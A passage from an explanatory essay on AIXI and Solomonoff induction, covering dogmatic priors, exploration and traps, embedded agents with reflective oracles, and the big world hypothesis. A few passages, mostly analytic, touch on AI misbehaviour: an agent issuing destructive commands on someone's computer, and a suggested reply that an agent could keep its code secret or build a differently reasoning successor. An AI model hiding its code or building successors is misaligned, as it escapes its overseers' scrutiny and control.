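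A dogmatic machine can be close to an ordinary one, even though nobody would choose it on purpose. With ε = 0.01, ordinary programs need only about 7 extra bits to run on it. Those bits raise the upper bound on Solomonoff induction's total squared error by 7 × ln 2, or about 4.9, but they can determine whether AIXI ever finds the better lever.

The same constructions undermine the claim that AIXI is optimal. AIXI is guaranteed the highest Legg-Hutter score only if the score uses the same machine as the agent. If the score uses a different machine, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum for some choice of machine.

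A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy does too, because for any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

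One repair would be to find a natural universal machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he sought doesn't exist. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen. The other repair is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends, which has its own drawbacks.

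Some critics worry about the Solomonoff prior whichever universal machine defines it. The prior penalises programs for length but not for running time, so it could give weight to a short program that simulates a universe in which a civilisation evolves. If that civilisation ran many simulations of our world and planned to alter them at some point, a Solomonoff predictor might have to expect the alterations.

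AIXI's defender at first dismissed this argument, partly because every day without an alteration is evidence against it. But the civilisation could keep starting new simulations from the present state of our world, so that evidence would never build up. The defender now finds the argument plausible, but considers it a needlessly complicated example of a bad prior. The argument has little bearing on current networks, which could not run a program that simulates a universe.

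The defender responds to the dogmatic prior by arguing that the choice of machine encodes knowledge, so a bad choice naturally has bad effects. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its actions, and people can correct its other beliefs by giving it a suitable history as data. In the lever example, a history in which someone pulls the right lever and ordinary rewards follow would reduce the probability of the hell hypothesis to zero.

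But another hell hypothesis might predict punishment only for departures after step 1,000, so people might have to keep supplying demonstrations. The reply also concedes that AIXI needs either a good prior or a good teacher. That is a reasonable requirement for a learning algorithm, but it means AIXI's equation doesn't pick out a single ideal agent.

Other Bayesian agents share the problem. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under a condition that they conjectured it satisfies except in exotic cases. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) disprove the conjecture in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. For any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, they construct a reference machine and a computable environment in which the agent never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs. Kim and Lee's randomised version doesn't rely on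 the conjecture.

A network trained by policy gradient can get stuck in a similar way, even though it has no hypothesis about hell. For example, the office robot with one weight almost never tried the keypad, so it usually learned nothing about it. Pretraining makes this less likely because it gives the network a huge record of people's actions and their results, much as AIXI's defender recommends.

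### Exploration and traps

AIXI can stop exploring too early even if its prior wasn't designed to make it do so. It runs an experiment only if it expects to gain more reward from the result than it gives up by experimenting, and its early estimate of that gain may be wrong. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI doesn't perform optimally on average in the long run, disproving a conjecture by Hutter.

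Researchers use two standards for long-run performance. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, its expected return approaches the best return still available. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over time goes to zero, so it can explore forever if it does so less and less often. Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that, for any reasonable way of discounting future rewards, no deterministic agent meets the strong standard in all computable environments. They also showed that no computable agent meets even the weak one.

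A choice between two levers shows why determinism is a problem. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull and the right lever has given nothing so far. If the agent keeps going back to test the right lever, it forgoes 0.5 each time, so its performance never settles at the optimum.

If the agent stops testing the right lever after step 1,000, it fails in a second world, where that lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull from step 1,001. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it never finds out which one it is in. The second world is computable, because a program only needs to store the step at which the agent stops testing.

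An agent that explores at random can avoid both failures. Suppose it tests the right lever at step *t* with probability 1/*t*. The expected reward lost to exploring at each step shrinks towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent is certain to test the lever again, however long ago it last did so.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, an agent that uses randomness more selectively. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. The paper proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including probabilistic ones, if it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

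This repair is risky because some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a robot always has ten actions available, and one of them sends it down a flight of stairs and destroys it. If the robot acts at random on 1% of steps, its chance of destruction is 0.1% per step. It has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000.

Exploring with probability 1/*t* is safer, giving the robot nearly a one in four chance of surviving a million steps. But because these probabilities add up to infinity, the robot is certain to fall down the stairs eventually, just as it is certain to retest a lever. If it explores rarely enough to keep the sum finite, it may survive, but it may also never find the better lever.

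As with AIQI's guarantee, the fall doesn't count as a failure under either standard because, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out, the best policy from inside a trap does just as badly as the trapped agent. BayesExp, a version of AIXI with extra exploration, meets the weak standard whichever machine defines its prior. Leike and Hutter similarly object that it has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

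The strongest reply in AIXI's defense is that an agent is right to refuse an experiment that looks too risky. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and finds a button that will permanently change its reward to either 1 or 0 per step. It can't learn which without pressing the button. The sensible rule is to press if the probability of a reward of 1 is above one half, and AIXI follows this rule.

An agent that must eventually press every button would be worse than AIXI, so AIXI's failure to meet these standards is more a flaw in the standards than in AIXI. But whether AIXI presses the button then depends entirely on its prior, and the choice of universal Turing machine can make that prior almost anything.

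Developers of current systems mostly avoid traps by training agents where mistakes are reversible, as in a game that restarts, or on recordings.

An agent working on someone's computer has no such protection, and if it picks commands by sampling from probabilities, the same arithmetic applies as for the robot. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of a destructive command at each step, it has a 63% chance of issuing at least one within 100,000 steps. Keeping backups or blocking certain commands would help more than slightly reducing the chance at each step.

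### An agent outside its world

AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program can compute AIXI. Its hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains a second AIXI, which is known as the grain of truth problem. AIXI might still predict the other agent well, but the usual proof that its predictions converge to the truth no longer applies.

Adding the missing hypotheses doesn't solve this. Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly show heads or tails, and Ann wins when they match and Bob wins when they don't. Ann considers only two hypotheses, that Bob always shows heads and that he always shows tails, so her best policy is to copy his last move. If Bob works this out, his best policy is to alternate, which neither of Ann's hypotheses allows. If Ann adds alternation to her hypotheses, her best policy changes and Bob's hypotheses about her are out of date.

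Meulemans and colleagues describe this circularity as the core of the grain of truth problem. The solution has to be a set of hypotheses that already contains the best agents that use that set.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found such a set using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that a program can ask whether the probability that some machine outputs 1 is greater than a given number. The machine may itself use the oracle, which seems to lead to a paradox.

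For example, a program could query the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random. With a fair coin flip, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle may give either answer when the true probability equals the threshold in the query.

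Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, and Leike and colleagues later proved that some are limit computable. If AIXI's hypotheses are machines with access to such an oracle, they include worlds with other agents of the same kind. But each agent still treats itself as separate from the world.

Meulemans and colleagues remove that separation. Each of their embedded agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, which generates the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. They prove that the agent has a grain of truth with either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor.

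| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can ask about | The output of any machine that uses the oracle | The predictions of the universal mixture itself |
| Machines that never finish | The oracle assigns their missing probability arbitrarily | They add nothing to the prediction |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents share one |
| Planning | Without limit | A finite number of steps, which can grow over time |

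The new inductor is closer in spirit to Solomonoff induction, but it restricts the agents more.

An embedded agent can use its own choice as evidence about other agents. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the other will make the same choice. Then its expected rewards are

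*cooperate: 3q*

*defect: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q*

Cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7 (about 0.71). Against an exact copy, *q* is 1, so cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed would always defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does.

Ortega and colleagues treated this kind of reasoning as an error when their lever agent took its own guess as evidence. There, the guess was unrelated to the lever's payout rate, but a copy's move is linked to the agent's own. An embedded agent with a grain of truth should learn this difference for actions it keeps taking, but it may delude itself until then.

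Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly because current language models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities, which do not easily allow for the do(*a*) correction.

The Solomonoff prior also favours universes in which agents resemble each other, because those universes have shorter descriptions. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two different agents takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while one with two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's policy and its environment carry some information about each other, whichever machine defines the prior.

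When their agents interact, each one's policy eventually comes close to the best response to its own beliefs. This makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The result also has demanding assumptions:

- The agents have access to an oracle that no ordinary program can compute exactly.
- A machine with access to the same oracle can run the environment and all the other agents.
- Each agent's mixture gives every action a probability above zero in every situation, because otherwise its prediction of what follows would be undefined.
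- The agents plan without limit, or plan further and more accurately as time goes on. The reference-machine result against fixed planning depths applies here too.

AIXI is separate from the world it acts on, and it gives no weight to the idea that a computer inside that world produces its actions. Critics often warn that an approximation of AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on its own computer. A defender of AIXI replies that it could learn that events in the world affect whether its body obeys it by first suffering milder damage.

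This would work for partial damage, like a loose wire or a weak battery. It is less likely to work for the anvil, which is a trap, because the agent can't learn from a blow that destroys it.

The defender also expects that a very small change to AIXI will fix most problems of this kind. Humans managed for thousands of years while believing their minds were separate from their bodies, and language model training doesn't address the issue at all. These are good reasons to think an agent can be very capable without a correct theory of itself.

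The claim about a small change is more doubtful, because Meulemans and colleagues kept AIXI's general form but needed an imaginary oracle and a different rule for using evidence. The defender agrees with the critics that AIXI has nothing to offer on self-improvement, since an agent outside the world can't rewrite itself.

A related criticism is that AIXI would bargain badly with someone who could read its code. One reply is that such encounters almost never happen, and that a causal reasoner could keep its code secret or build a successor that reasons differently. This reply is fair for a lone agent but weaker for software that people copy, because two agents built on the same language model may often meet, and how one behaves is very good evidence of how the other will.

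Language models are already more like embedded agents than AIXI is, because pretraining teaches one network to predict both actions and percepts. They don't have a grain of truth either, since no network can contain an exact model of a world that includes several networks of its own size. Meulemans and colleagues also point out that training with model-free reinforcement learning works poorly if the other agents are learning too, because it improves a policy on past data.

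### A small agent in a big world

In many textbook problems, developers can make an agent large enough to represent everything relevant about its environment. In 2024, Javed and Sutton set out the big world hypothesis, the premise that real agents are never in this position and so have to keep learning.

Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms with one lever each. In half the rooms the lever gives a reward 90% of the time, and in the other half it gives one 10% of the time. Nothing ever changes, so an agent with enough memory could learn every lever once and then stop learning.

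Now suppose the agent can remember only one number and makes 100 pulls in each room before moving on. If it never changes that number, the best choice is 0.5, which gives a log-loss of 100 bits per room. If it starts again at 0.5 in each room and updates by Bayes' rule, it loses less than 48 bits per room. The world is stationary, but the agent has to keep learning because it can't remember everything.

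*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) formalizes the hypothesis. It places the agent inside a world that can run any program. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules turn the cells of an infinite grid on and off. The agent is a pattern in a finite number of these cells. However large the agent is, the world is larger, and there are sequences of behaviour the agent cannot produce. AIXI, by contrast, has no computational limits and is not part of the world it acts on.

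They then propose an objective called interactivity:

*interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour given past behaviour)*

where K is the length of the shortest program, and behaviour includes the agent's inputs as well as its outputs. If an agent's next stretch of behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 200 bits given its past, its interactivity is 800. An agent that repeats one action has a low score because its behaviour is simple, and an agent that acts at random has a low score because its past doesn't help to predict its future.

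Since nobody can compute K, the paper uses prediction error instead. The agent tries to act in ways that create a large difference between the errors of a predictor that has stopped learning and one that continues. The paper proves that such an agent is limited by its capacity and suboptimal if it stops learning.

The second half of this theorem is less informative than it sounds. The objective measures the benefit of continued learning, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary reward, such as a cleaning robot, has to keep learning. The example of the rooms supports that claim more directly, but only for an agent with very little memory.

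Lewandowski and colleagues also tested whether networks could keep their interactivity high when an agent observed only its own actions. Deep networks with ReLU, a standard nonlinear function, failed to do so and produced no predictable pattern. Deep linear networks, which can represent far fewer functions, sustained their interactivity and did better with more layers. This suggests that ordinary deep networks have trouble learning indefinitely, but the task has no external world, so the result is weak evidence about agents that interact with one.

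A language model with frozen weights can still learn to some extent in this sense. It could handle the 1,000 rooms by using its context window to adapt to each lever. It would have trouble with a new task that required more than its weights and context could provide together.

A small agent also has to choose what to model. One answer is value equivalence, where the agent models only what affects its values. AIXI never faces this choice because it keeps every hypothesis and works out all their consequences. A real agent may be unsure whether a 200-digit number is prime, even though the answer follows from rules it knows. Solomonoff's mixture does not represent that kind of uncertainty.

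AIXI's defender concedes that Solomonoff induction is probably an unrealistic model of bounded reasoners, but still finds it valuable as the limit they approach. On this view, how an early superintelligence copes with limited computation may not matter much for its most important properties.

That is plausible for some properties. For example, the planning robot had a reason to try the keypad because it had a long horizon and was uncertain about the source of its reward, and the robot needed only two hypotheses. It is much less plausible for an agent's mistakes. Where a small agent fails will often depend on what it forgets, leaves out of its model or has no time to calculate, and AIXI's equation includes none of these limits.
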